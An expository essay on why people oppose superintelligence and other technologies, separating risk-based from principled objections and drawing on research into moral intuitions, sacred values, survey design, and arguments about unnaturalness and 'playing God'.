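# Naturalness, consent and "playing God" in public resistance to AI

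## Two ways to object to a technology

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build computer systems that can do what otherwise takes human intelligence, such as writing, planning or proving theorems. Several leading companies want to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a survey in which 58% of US voters opposed superintelligence. Much of the argument concerns catastrophic risk, the chance of harm as severe as societal collapse or human extinction, and specialists disagree widely about how large that chance is. Some of the resistance, though, seems to be partly or entirely about other things. People also object that artificial minds are unnatural, that their makers are playing God, or that nobody asked everyone else for permission.

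The difference is easy to miss because both kinds of objector can want the same law. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. More than 71,000 people have signed it. Imagine two signatories, Ruth and Daniel. Ruth signed because she thinks superintelligence might kill everyone. If scientists she trusted showed her that it was safe, she would want it built, if only for the new medicines. Daniel signed because he thinks human beings have no business making minds greater than their own. He would still want the ban even if he saw the same evidence.

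Ruth has a consequentialist objection, which rests on expected harms and benefits and would no longer hold if the benefits proved to outweigh the harms. Daniel's objection is non-consequentialist because it rests at least partly on something other than outcomes, such as a right, a duty or a limit on what humans may do. *Bioengineering microbial communities*, a 2016 article on attitudes to engineered microbes, makes a similar distinction between "instrumental" concerns about interfering with nature, which are assessments of risk and benefit, and "ideational" ones. People's words alone are not enough to tell which kind of objection they have. Someone who calls a food unnatural may mean only that natural food is healthier, which is a claim about consequences.

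The distinction also doesn't depend on how strongly people feel. Ruth may campaign harder than Daniel. And Daniel's objection doesn't have to be absolute. He might accept superintelligence if it were the only way to stop a plague, in which case his principle matters but can be outweighed.

The statement covers both kinds of objection. Its signatories want the prohibition to stay until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Scientific consensus would satisfy Ruth. Public buy-in is a separate demand, since a safe superintelligence that most people refused would still not meet it. In the press release for the statement, Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the organisers complain that companies are proceeding without "broad public consent". One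 signatory wrote in a forum post, *The perpetual technological cage*, that without a global consensus everyone will share the risks but not the upside. This complaint is partly about who gets the benefits, so it would remain even if the benefits outweighed the risks overall.

Real people often mix the two kinds of reason. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 participants about possible uses of AI, from a meal planner to a primary school teacher. For each use, participants said whether a technology like this should exist, gave a reason, and named a condition under which they would change their minds. The researchers used a language model to classify the answers as cost-benefit reasoning, rule-based reasoning, both or unclear, and checked its work against 100 answers that people had classified. Rule-based reasoning was most common, at 30%, for the AI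 teacher, which was also the use participants found least acceptable. But the rules tended to include claims about consequences. One participant insisted that "a human touch is 100% necessary"; others who wanted a human in the role said that AI would lack empathy, or that humans need human interaction. Such answers are hard to classify, and probably combine a limit on what machines may do with a prediction that children would be lonely. A person who holds both objections and then learns that the technology is safe still has one of them, and so looks just like Daniel to an observer.

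### Intuitions and stated reasons

Asking people for their reasons may not tell Ruth from Daniel, because a reason can come after the verdict it supports. Psychologists call a quick judgement that arrives without conscious steps an intuition. The best-known argument that intuitions drive moral judgement is Haidt (2001), *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*. Haidt describes a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, and come to no harm. Most people who hear it immediately say that the pair did wrong, and only then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding or emotional damage, but the story has ruled out both. Eventually many say that they can't explain why it is wrong but just know that it is, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding.

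Haidt proposes that intuition usually produces the moral judgement and that reasoning follows, mostly to persuade other people. Earlier researchers had found that people who condemned such things as abortion or pornography also cited harmful consequences, while people who did not condemn them generally cited none, and had concluded that beliefs about harm shaped the judgements. Haidt replied that the condemnation may equally well have produced the belief in harm. He and two colleagues then asked American and Brazilian participants about offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's dead pet dog. Most participants agreed that nobody got hurt and usually still called the acts wrong. How much an act bothered them predicted their verdict better than their claims about harm did. So when opponents of AI also rate it as dangerous in opinion polls, pollsters cannot tell from the ratings alone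 whether the opposition or the belief in danger came first.

Haidt presented this model as a plausible alternative, not as established fact, and it has critics. Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, argued that reasoning can sometimes interrupt the automatic judgement instead of merely serving it. The incest story also applies only partly to superintelligence. The story was written to exclude every harm, which nobody can do for superintelligence, because plausible harms are plentiful and experts take some of them seriously. Someone who opposed it on intuition alone would therefore never run out of reasons and never be dumbfounded.

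*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) shows how easily people produce reasons for moral positions. The experimenters asked 160 passers-by in a park to mark their agreement with moral statements on a clipboard. A hidden strip of paper then peeled away and reversed the meaning of two statements, so that someone who had agreed with forbidding mass surveillance of e-mail now appeared to have agreed with permitting it. When asked to read out and explain their answers, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and they often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked. People with stronger views noticed more often, but participants still missed nearly a third of the reversals even when their answers were at the extreme ends of the scale. People can still have moral views, but a fluent explanation of a view is weak evidence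 of what led to it.

Most polling on AI is poorly suited to detecting intuitions. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of 189 public opinion studies from 2014 to 2023 and found that 88% of the questions concerned what people know or believe about AI, while only 4% concerned emotional responses. Beliefs here include evaluations, so the 88% could include some moral verdicts. Pollsters who ask people for their reasons often provide a fixed list. In Bryson Gillette's survey *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 30% of US adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed. The firm asked respondents to rate six risks, including loss of control and human extinction, as reasons against developing it. Daniel's reason is not one of the six. He would probably pick "transformation of human society and values" as the closest option,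 and the results would then record him as worried about a side effect.

Better survey questions exist. *Just wrong?*, a study of moral dumbfounding in non-Western samples, let participants answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason", and a pollster could offer the same answer about AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of opinion on autonomous weapons in nine countries, measured principled opposition directly by asking whether people agreed with three statements, including that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. It acknowledges that studying opposition that depends on results would require different questions, which varied civilian harm or battlefield performance. But agreement with the three statements can also reflect concern about results. One of them says that using such weapons is morally unacceptable, and someone who expects them to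 kill many civilians could agree with that on consequentialist grounds.

### Two meanings of "outran the risk"

People often say that opposition to genetically modified food and human cloning was out of proportion to the risk. They may mean that the public opposed these technologies more than experts' estimates of the danger would justify, or that opponents went further than *their own* estimates would justify. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the other.

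Suppose experts think a technology has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, which would count as a loss of 100 points, and expect it to bring benefits worth 10 points. The expected loss is 0.01 × 100, or 1 point, so on the experts' figures the technology is well worth having. Suppose four members of the public are considering the same technology.

| Respondent | Own estimate of risk | Own estimate of benefit | Policy view |
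|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 20% (expected loss: 20 points) | 10 points | Ban it |
| Priya | 1% (expected loss: 1 point) | 0 points | Ban it |
| Daniel | 1% (expected loss: 1 point) | 10 points | Ban it |
| Tom | 1% (expected loss: 1 point) | 10 points | Allow it |

Ruth, Priya and Daniel all oppose the technology more than the experts' figures justify. But Ruth's and Priya's views follow from their own estimates. Priya sees no benefit, so she thinks even a small risk is not worth taking. If she and Ruth are mistaken, they are mistaken about the facts. Only Daniel opposes the technology more than his own beliefs about its harms and benefits justify. Tom holds exactly the same beliefs and would allow the technology, so those beliefs cannot explain why the two men disagree. Surveys need to ask about benefits as well as risks, because a researcher who asked only about risk would wrongly group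 Priya with Daniel.

So only a gap between a person's policy view and their own estimates suggests a non-consequentialist motive, and even that doesn't prove one. Daniel might think a catastrophe would be far worse than 100 points, or he might dislike gambling with large stakes even at good odds. Either would give him a consequentialist case for the ban.

The opposite error is more troublesome, because Ruth's 20% may not be independent of her moral views. Liu and Ditto (2013) found in *What Dilemma?* that the more inherently immoral people thought an act, the less likely they thought it was to bring benefits. In *What is right is right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto call the general process "factualization", in which people build factual-sounding justifications for their moral evaluations. According to *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, a Pacific Standard magazine report on the research, Liu and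 Ditto think people rarely say that a practice is wrong and should be illegal even if the ban does damage. It is more comfortable to believe that what is wrong is also harmful. As Haidt's argument about correlation shows, a link between moral views and factual beliefs cannot by itself establish which shapes which. But if moral views do shape risk estimates, surveys will undercount the people who share Daniel's motive, because some of them will give a high figure for the risk and look like Ruth.

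### What an assurance of safety should change

One way around this is to see how people respond when the facts, or supposed facts, change. *Climate solution or corporate co-optation?*, a study of American and Canadian views on gene editing in farming, points out that proponents of genetic engineering have often assumed the public will accept it after learning of its benefits. Whether they are right depends on why people object. Each of the three explanations below predicts how opponents of a technology will respond to an announcement that it is safe.

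If people support a ban because they think the risk is high, those who believe the announcement should lower their estimate of the risk and support the ban less. If they support it out of moral conviction, their support should hardly change, even if they accept every word. Their estimate of the risk may fall, or, if Liu and Ditto are right, it may stay high as they find a new harm whenever someone rules out an old one. If they support the ban out of distrust, neither their estimate nor their opposition should change, because they don't regard the announcement as evidence. But both should shift if a body they trust makes the same announcement.

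So people who still oppose a technology after being assured that it is safe may object on principle, or they may distrust the assurance. Such distrust is common with AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. If a company told these people that its superintelligence was safe and they still opposed it, that wouldn't show that they objected on principle. They might be reasoning as Ruth does, from a risk estimate that the company had given them no good reason to revise. The Quinnipiac respondents also backed independent safety standards for AI developers by 86% to 9%, which suggests that many of them care who does the checking.

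An experimenter could separate the explanations by varying the speaker and then asking for the risk estimate again. An easier method is to remove the speaker and ask people to *suppose* that the facts are favourable, as researchers do when they ask whether a practice should be prohibited however great its benefits and however small its risks. Distrust has much less scope to affect the answers, because respondents don't have to take anyone's word for the facts, though a wary respondent may still refuse to imagine them.

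*Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes how Simon Friis and James Riley used a version of this method for jobs. They asked 2,357 US adults to rate occupations twice, first with AI as it stood and then imagining AI that did the work better than humans and at lower cost. The share of occupations that the public supported automating rose from 30% to 58%. Imagining better and cheaper AI made no difference for a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists. Most of the resistance was therefore like Ruth's, and the part that persisted was like Daniel's. But Friis and Riley asked respondents to suppose that AI was competent, not that it was safe, and a person can accept that a superintelligence would be competent and fear it for exactly that reason.

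## Sacred values and the refusal to trade

Some people want a practice banned even when asked to suppose that it is safe and hugely beneficial, and they may add that no benefit could ever change their minds. Psychologists began studying such answers in the 1990s, mostly with questions about forests, endangered species and human life. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) described protected values as ones that resist trade-offs with other values, particularly economic ones. Someone with a protected value for ancient forest will refuse to have it cut down for jobs, lower taxes or anything else. In economic terms, the rate of exchange is infinite, because no amount of the other good makes up for the loss.

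Baron and Spranca thought that protected values come from rules about actions, and that people care about their own part in a transaction as well as its results. That would explain an otherwise odd finding in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000). People with a protected value for forests say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would not affect the share price or anyone else's behaviour.

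*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance", so that its members may not even compare it with ordinary goods. Researchers often use this term and Baron and Spranca's interchangeably, although this definition concerns what a group lets its members consider and Baron and Spranca's concerns what a person will accept.

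### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

Most trade-offs exchange one ordinary good for another, such as money for a house, and hardly anyone minds. A taboo trade-off exchanges a sacred value for an ordinary good, such as a life for money. A tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another, such as one child's life against another's.

Fiske and Tetlock point out in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people who are asked what their children are worth in money find the question morally offensive as well as confusing. Difficulty with the calculation therefore doesn't fully explain why people refuse taboo trade-offs. Tetlock and colleagues argue that some commitments rule out the comparison itself, so that anyone who puts any price on a friendship is no longer a proper friend. If they are right, refusing to calculate is part of having the commitment rather than a failure of reasoning.

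Communities differ in which exchanges they consider taboo. In the early 1990s, Tetlock and colleagues asked student political activists about nine such exchanges, including the sale of votes, organs and adoption rights. The socialists, liberals and conservatives were outraged, but the libertarians hardly minded.

A second experiment tested whether people object only to the outcome of a taboo trade-off or also to someone considering it. Each of 228 participants read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, who manages health care at a hospital. In the taboo versions, Robert can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that will save five-year-old Johnny or on other hospital needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries. In the tragic versions, he has one liver for two equally sick boys. Robert either decides quickly and easily or agonises for a long time, and he either saves Johnny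 or doesn't. Participants rated his decision on scales such as moral to immoral, and the researchers combined the ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

Participants felt little outrage (1.5) when Robert quickly chose Johnny over the money. When he chose Johnny after long thought, outrage rose to 3.4, although the boy lived and the hospital paid the same amount in both versions. Outrage was highest, at 5.7, when Robert thought for a long time and then kept the money. But when he had to choose which of two boys would get the only liver, participants were less outraged by a slow decision (3.2) than by a quick one (4.4), and it made little difference which boy he saved.

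Johnny's fate can't explain why Robert's hesitation more than doubled the outrage. A consequentialist might object to the hesitation because an administrator who wavers over one child may let the next one die. But when Robert had to choose between the two boys, participants wanted him to hesitate, even though hesitating helped neither boy. This suggests that they were also judging the respect he showed for life.

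A taboo trade-off is easy to redescribe as a tragic one. Better equipment and doctors save lives, so Robert could truthfully describe his choice as one between saving Johnny and saving future patients. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once it is redescribed as tragic or routine.

### Four survey statements

Researchers need a simpler way to find sacred values in a large survey. In a survey about genetically modified (GM) food, 859 people in the US agreed or disagreed with each of four statements adapted from Baron and Spranca. *Absolute Opposition to GM*, the survey's supplement, lists the statements.

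| Statement about the practice | What researchers use it to find |
|---|---|
| "I do not oppose this" | Whether the respondent is an opponent at all |
| It should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks" | Consequence insensitivity, meaning that no result would justify the practice |
| It is "equally wrong" to allow some of it as to allow twice as much, because "the amount doesn't matter" | Concern with the act itself and not with the size of its effects |
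| It would be "wrong even in a country where everyone thought it was not wrong" | A belief about right and wrong, as opposed to a taste or a local custom |

Someone who opposes the practice and agrees with the statement about prohibition counts as an absolutist opponent. The statements about quantity and about other countries are less direct, and a study by Lim and Baron shows how much they add. In 1996, Lim and Baron asked students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States about 20 actions, such as logging untouched forest, selling organs and paying the lowest possible wages. For each action, students could say that they did not oppose it, that it should be allowed only if the benefits were great enough, or that it should not be allowed under any circumstances. Students chose the last, absolute answer 55% of the time.

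Absolute opponents were less likely than other opponents to say that an action was worse if twice as many people did it (36% against 50%). They also felt more strongly, which would lead us to expect the opposite. But half of the other opponents didn't think that doubling made things worse either, so the answer is weak evidence about any one person. The statement about other countries is also weak evidence, because 87% of absolute opponents and 62% of the others said that the action would be wrong even where everyone thought it was fine. People can hold that view without being absolute opponents, just as a person can believe that lying is wrong everywhere and still lie to save a life.

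In the GM survey, the researchers excluded roughly a tenth of respondents for inconsistent answers. About half of respondents then counted as absolutists when either of these two statements replaced the one about prohibition.

Asking people whether superintelligence should be prohibited however great the benefits misses principles that can be outweighed. Someone who objects to superintelligence on principle, but would accept it to stop a plague, has to disagree with the prohibition. A survey would then group them with people who only weigh harms against benefits.

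### When absolutes conflict

Suppose a government regards forests and human lives as infinitely valuable, and can only build a hospital by clearing a forest. Both the gain and the loss would be infinite, and infinity minus infinity has no definite value, so the calculation gives no answer. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that infinite value is a coherent idea. Baron and Leshner note that infinite values also make averages useless, because if one respondent puts an infinite value on a forest, the average is infinite regardless of what everyone else says.

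Absolute values, also called protected values, conflict much less often if they are rules against certain actions. Someone who must never fell a forest and never kill a person can usually obey both rules by doing neither. Absolute duties to act are much harder to combine, because a person who had to protect every forest and prevent every death would never be finished. Baron and Ritov (2009), in *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments*, argue that such duties are relatively rare for this reason. But Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that protected values in their environmental scenarios went more often with an obligation to act than with a prohibition. People with several such obligations can easily find them in conflict.

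Baron and Leshner asked 52 participants to imagine being the US president and to consider cuts to ten programmes, including famine relief, the protection of endangered species and cancer surgery for the poor. The researchers then presented each participant with pairs of programmes that the participant had treated as protected. In about two-thirds of these conflicts between protected programmes, participants called neither cut morally wrong. They said that both cuts would be wrong in only 7%, although two true absolutes would seem to require that answer. In 23% they said that choices like this can always be avoided, about twice as often as they said it about pairs of ordinary values.

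So when two protected values conflicted, most people were willing to trade one for the other, and some denied that the conflict could happen. However, Baron and Leshner defined protected values broadly in this experiment. They included programmes that a participant wanted to protect only because one cut might lead to others, which probably made protected values look more flexible than they were.

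### How stated absolutes bend

Baron and Leshner suspected that many absolute answers are hasty generalisations. A person may agree that no benefit is worth the loss of a rainforest without having considered a benefit such as a cure for malaria. In one experiment, they asked people about eight actions, such as causing fish species to go extinct, and then asked some participants to try to think of benefits that would justify the actions. Among participants who did this for half of the actions, absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% on those actions and hardly changed on the others.

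Most of the benefits participants came up with were of the same kind as the loss, such as sacrificing some lives to save more lives, or some species to save more species. These are tragic trade-offs, so a person could accept them and still refuse money. The effect was not always large. In an earlier experiment, 50 students looked for counterexamples to their absolute answers and could then take those answers back, but they changed only about 10% of them.

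Making the harm unlikely had a clearer effect, though in principle it shouldn't matter. If no benefit can make up for losing a species, then no benefit can justify repeatedly taking a 10% chance of losing one. After 50 independent decisions, the chance of having lost at least one species is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%.

To test this, Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to act as regulators and decide whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from a stomach ache for one eater in a million to the extinction of several species. For a given harm, some participants said the wheat was acceptable only if it caused no harm at all, or was unacceptable even then. Yet when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, these participants approved the wheat in 43% of cases. When the chance of harm was one in ten, they approved it in 8%. Participants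 without an absolute objection approved it in 86% and 34% of cases, so those with one were much more cautious. But few of the absolute objections were to genetic engineering itself, since participants said the wheat would be unacceptable even without any harm in only 4% of answers.

Baron and Leshner considered whether people just treat one in ten million as zero, and in a further experiment they varied the amount of harm, from one occurrence to 125, as well as its probability. Absolute objectors responded to the amount about as much as other participants did, although they had said that a single occurrence was too many. Rounding small probabilities down to zero cannot explain that response. The order of the questions also mattered. People accepted about 36% of the harms that violated their absolute values if they rated the harms first, but only 18% if they had already stated the values,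 perhaps because they were trying to stay consistent with a principle they had just announced.

Baron and Leshner concluded that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". Their results on small and unlikely harms support this better than their results on counterexamples, which left most absolute answers unchanged. Their samples were also small and mostly students. Tanner and Medin found that people with strong protected values gave the same answers whether outcomes were described positively or negatively, while people with few such values were easily swayed by the description. People may therefore relax an absolute value when the harm is tiny but hold it quite firmly otherwise.

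The way researchers ask also affects how absolute people seem. Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, found the usual indifference to quantity with one method of asking but not with another. Bartels (2008) found that people's moral rules affected their approval of a harmful decision when they judged it on its own, but that the total harm mattered instead when they judged two decisions side by side. Most statements pollsters use to detect sacred values describe one practice on its own, which may bring out people's rules more than a real policy choice would.

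### Four readings of an absolute answer

Suppose a pollster asks whether courts should let a machine pass criminal sentences. Nadia, Owen, Marta and Felix all agree that this should be prohibited, no matter how great the benefits or how small the risks. The pollster then asks whether they would allow it in a court where the judges take bribes, if ten years of independent tests had shown the machine's sentences to be fairer.

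Nadia still says no. She believes that only a human being may condemn another, and that a defendant is owed this even if the human judges worse. Her answer reflects a real constraint, which the statement about prohibition is meant to identify. When Baron and Leshner gave 50 people a choice of explanations for their views on 15 actions, the most common choice, made in 38% of cases, was that they could not imagine any situation in which the action was acceptable. This option is the closest to Nadia's view, though a person can fail to imagine an exception without ruling one out. She might also let a machine set parking fines. That wouldn't show that her principle was insincere, because she may not regard a parking fine as condemning anyone.

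Owen hesitates. He accepts that a machine would be better in some courts, but thinks officials are bad at telling which ones, and that a flat ban will do less damage than their mistakes. His "never" is a rule of thumb, and his objection is consequentialist. In *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, Baron gives the example of a rule against killing non-combatants, which may work best if people follow it even when breaking it seems better. Rules like this also save effort. People who don't drink, to use an example from The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, never have to decide whether they have had enough. In Baron and Leshner's study, participants said in 9% of cases that justified exceptions exist but people cannot recognise them, and in 28% that the action was unacceptable as a general rule but that they would make exceptions if they were sure enough.

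After refusing absolutely, Marta, a defence lawyer, offers to let the machine recommend a sentence if a judge has to approve it. She would have accepted this from the start, but she thinks that people who open with a compromise end up with less. Her refusal was a bargaining posture, and it doesn't show whether her objection is about outcomes or principle. Lim and Baron looked for such posturing by asking people whether it is all right to exaggerate one's opposition in public discussion. Absolute opponents agreed slightly more often than other opponents (50% against 43%), but for nine of the 20 actions they agreed less often. Lim and Baron concluded that posturing could not be the only source of absolute answers. Their test would miss anyone who exaggerates and won't admit it.

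Felix asks who ran the tests. He never accepted that the risks could be small, so when he agreed to the ban, he was thinking of the risky machines he expects courts to buy. He would change his mind if he came to trust the evidence, as Ruth would about superintelligence. This kind of disbelief is hard to remove by instruction. Baron and Leshner told participants in their wheat experiment to suppose that the probabilities came from the most objective source they could imagine. Even so, in 16% of the answers, participants said that the wheat would be acceptable if people were certain it would do no harm, but that people could never be certain.

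## Unnaturalness and playing God

Nadia can state her principle, which is that only a human being may condemn another. Many people who refuse a technology outright say, more vaguely, that it is unnatural or that its makers are playing God. Philosophers have often dismissed such talk. *Playing God* (Simons, 2022) lists some of their verdicts on the second phrase, among them "muddle-headed", "unhelpful as an analytic tool" and "a facile journalistic cliché". But people keep using both phrases, and it matters what they mean. Someone who calls a technology "unnatural" may mean that it is untested, which is like Ruth's objection, or that some things are not ours to make, which is like Daniel's.

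### Natural by origin, natural by content

Something is natural by origin if it came about without human intervention. It is natural by content if it consists of what nature also produces, even if people made it. Vanillin, the compound that gives vanilla most of its flavour, is the same molecule whether it comes from an orchid's seed pod or a factory. Factory vanillin is therefore natural by content but not by origin.

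The psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues tried to find out which of the two matters to people, in research that Waytz and Young (2019) draw on in *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*. For *Preference for natural* (2004), Rozin and six co-authors asked Americans to choose between natural and human-made versions of foods and medicines. People tended to prefer the natural version, especially of foods. Most of those who did kept to their choice when told to assume that it was no healthier or more effective, and most still did when told that the two versions were chemically identical. Rozin (2005) then asked people to rate how natural various things were before and after a change, and found that a thing's history mattered more than its contents. Inserting a gene from another species lowered the ratings far more than domestication did, although breeders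 change an animal's genes too.

So people's preference for natural products isn't based only on expecting them to be healthier. Some participants may have doubted that the two versions were identical, much as Felix doubted the tests of the sentencing machine. Someone can also prefer vanilla from a pod without thinking that the factory is doing something immoral or that the government should close it.

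People who call AI unnatural probably mean something more specific than that it is man-made, since spectacles are also man-made and hardly anyone objects to them. They may mean, for example, that a machine is doing work they think belongs to humans. Some studies covered in a later section ask people how unnatural a use of AI seems, and the answers may reflect that belief.

### From "unnatural" to "wrong"

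Written out, the argument is short:

1. Superintelligence is unnatural.
2. It is wrong to make unnatural things.
3. Therefore it is wrong to make superintelligence.

John Stuart Mill attacked arguments of this kind in his essay "Nature", published in 1874, the year after his death. He pointed out that "nature" can mean everything that exists or happens. In that sense, everything people make or do is natural, so premise 1 is false. "Nature" can also mean what happens without human intervention. Premise 1 is then true, but premise 2 condemns nearly every useful thing people have done. Mill's examples include bridges, wells, drained marshes and lightning rods.

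Premise 2 may sound plausible because "unnatural" sometimes just means "not as things should be". In that sense the premise is true by definition, but then premise 1 assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. Mill also denied that nature is a good model for conduct. Storms, famine and disease kill people slowly and at random, and we would imprison anyone who did this on purpose.

Mill's examples refute a rule against everything unnatural, but not the milder claim that unnaturalness always counts against a thing to some degree. Someone who holds the milder claim can say that a bridge is worth the loss, but they then have to explain what is lost.

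One explanation is that unnaturalness is a sign of unknown risk. Waytz and Young quote a 2015 newspaper article against GM food in which Mark Spitznagel and Nassim Taleb argued that nature built the tomato "by tinkering in small steps" and that errors in nature stay confined. On this view, a plant that people have eaten for centuries has passed a long test that a new one has barely begun. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the length of the test, not on who made the plant. Bread has been tested far longer than a virus that has just jumped from bats to humans, even though the virus is natural and bread is not.

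Bedau and Triant, two philosophers whose view Simons discusses, make the stronger claim that humans will never have enough information to assess an engineered organism fully, because organisms and ecosystems evolve and have emergent properties, which arise from the way their parts interact. Simons answers that a defender of this view would have to show both that no future civilisation could overcome the problem and that the problem doesn't affect all technology equally.

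The appeal to unknown risk applies well to superintelligence, since nobody has experience with it. But it is the same kind of objection as Ruth's, and enough good tests would remove it, if anyone could devise them.

The other explanation is that we owe respect to what we did not make. The political philosopher Michael Sandel argues that genetic engineering may erode our appreciation of the "gifted character" of human abilities, and that this would change our humility, responsibility and solidarity. A parent could share this worry even if they were sure that enhanced children would be healthy. The worry is harder to apply to AI, because genetic enhancement alters a child's inheritance, whereas a company that builds an AI system adds something new and leaves everyone's inheritance unchanged. It could still apply indirectly if people who relied on machines for everything stopped valuing the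 abilities they were born with, but that is a prediction about how AI affects people, and it might be false.

### What people mean by playing God

The charge of playing God depends less on nature. In a pilot study, Waytz and Young found that people thought drivers whose cars emit carbon monoxide were tampering with nature but not playing God. They thought airline executives who conspire to fix prices were playing God but not tampering with nature. Price-fixing has no obvious connection to religion or biology, so the charge seems to have more to do with power over other people than with either.

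However, the philosopher Gordon Graham objected that nobody can literally usurp God's role if there is no God. Mizrahi's *How to Play the "Playing God" Card* offers a version of the charge that atheists can use. God, whether or not such a being exists, is by definition all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. Humans are none of these, and they play God when they use a technology as though they were. To decide whether a technology involves playing God, Mizrahi asks whether it could get out of human control, whether it could have consequences that nobody foresaw, and whether people could misuse it. The more of these risks it has, the stronger the case for leaving the technology alone until we better understand how it could go wrong.

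Mizrahi applies the questions to AI, particularly autonomous weapons, which might select the wrong targets without a human noticing or fall into the hands of hackers. The questions fit AI easily, but they fit nearly everything else too. People can misuse a kitchen knife, and e-mail had consequences that its inventors didn't foresee. Because the questions concern only what *could* happen, and not how likely or how bad it would be, they give the same answer for superintelligence and e-mail. Simons raises the related problem that the account leaves unclear how close to all-knowing people would have to be to use a technology without playing God.

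Some critics think the reference to God is redundant and the argument is simply about consequences. Mizrahi disagrees, arguing that it compares human limits with the concept of God, contains no premise about cause and effect, and reaches a moral conclusion, not merely a practical one. This defence is weak because all three questions are about things going wrong, and Mizrahi accepts that the argument against a technology fails if every answer is no. The objection is therefore consequentialist, even if the concept of God is used to introduce it.

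It may also not be what people have in mind. Mizrahi proposes how people should use the phrase and doesn't claim to have studied how they do use it. Mizrahi quotes two answers from a 2018 Pew Research Center survey on genetically engineered animals, which suggest that usage varies. One respondent said of extinct species that "we have no right to bring animals back and play God". Mizrahi reads this as a worry about what could go wrong, but the respondent spoke of a right, and sounds more like Daniel. Another objected to making fish glow because it would be playing God for entertainment and would not help anyone. That person might well have accepted the same engineering if it cured a disease.

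Simons thinks that the charge of playing God often concerns questions that no amount of knowledge would settle. There is no sharp biological line between living and dead, but a hospital still has to decide whether to treat a patient or declare them dead. Every society therefore draws lines, which Simons calls symbolic distinctions, such as those between the living and the dead, persons and things, or the natural and the artificial. These lines are conventions, but people would never stop arguing about them if they saw them only as conventions, and religion has traditionally given them an authority that seems to come from outside society. On this reading, scientists play God when they cross or erase such a line, because they are claiming an authority that used to belong to religion. When the biologist Craig Venter set out to build a synthetic organism, the campaigning organisation ETC Group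 complained that he and his colleagues had "breached a societal boundary".

If Simons is right, pointing out that the boundary was always blurred doesn't answer the objection. People don't stop treating corpses with respect when they learn that corpses feel nothing, and they would think it right to bury someone who left no family to be upset. Simons's view accounts for objections like Daniel's better than Mizrahi's questions do, and it also explains why people so easily hold on to such objections after they have been refuted.

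But a society's need for some lines doesn't justify the particular lines it has. Slave-owning societies drew a line between persons and property that we now find monstrous, and many of their members also thought that it came from outside. Simons accepts that these distinctions change and doesn't regard arguments from playing God as decisive. Simons argues that people give up a distinction less through argument than through something like a religious conversion, and that scientists who want acceptance would do better to present their work as continuing an old practice than as a second creation. Simons is writing mainly about synthetic biology, but a machine that talks like a person blurs the line between persons and things.

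### Does the charge belittle God?

Hopkins (2002), in *Protecting God from Science and Technology*, argues that the charge of "playing God" ought to embarrass believers. In older stories about human pride, the attempt to rival God is futile. The builders of the Tower of Babel never threaten heaven, and their sin lies in their arrogance. In the Greek myth, by contrast, Prometheus does steal fire, and the gods are no longer the only ones who have it. Hopkins thinks that religious critics of biotechnology have drifted from the first kind of story to the second. One example is "Stealing God's Stuff", a 1994 editorial by the US senator Mark Hatfield about experiments on human embryos. The accompanying cartoon showed a burglar approaching God's safe with the key to it.

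A God whose powers humans can steal, and who needs laws to protect them, looks more like Zeus than like the God of Christianity. Parents used to tell their children that only God can make a tree. Hopkins remarks that if the critics get their way, an honest parent will have to say that the United States government permits only God to make one. Someone who finds God in whatever humans can't yet do will also have to narrow God's role with each invention. Hopkins retells a story about a preacher in rural Minnesota who warned his congregation that they would burn in hell unless they took down their lightning rods, because thunderbolts were God's to throw. A 14-year-old in the congregation firmly believed in hell but wondered how a steel rod could defeat the will of God.

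This is a good reply to the claim that only God *can* create life or minds, but a weaker reply to the claim that only God *may*. Many believers hold that God alone has the right to take an innocent life, without thinking that laws against murder make God look feeble. Hopkins notices that critics of cloning often talk about God's "prerogatives", which are rights and not powers, but treats this as part of the same drift. A believer who takes this line still has to explain how they know which activities God has reserved, and confidence is not enough, since the preacher in Minnesota was confident about lightning.

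### A rule of thumb that can misfire

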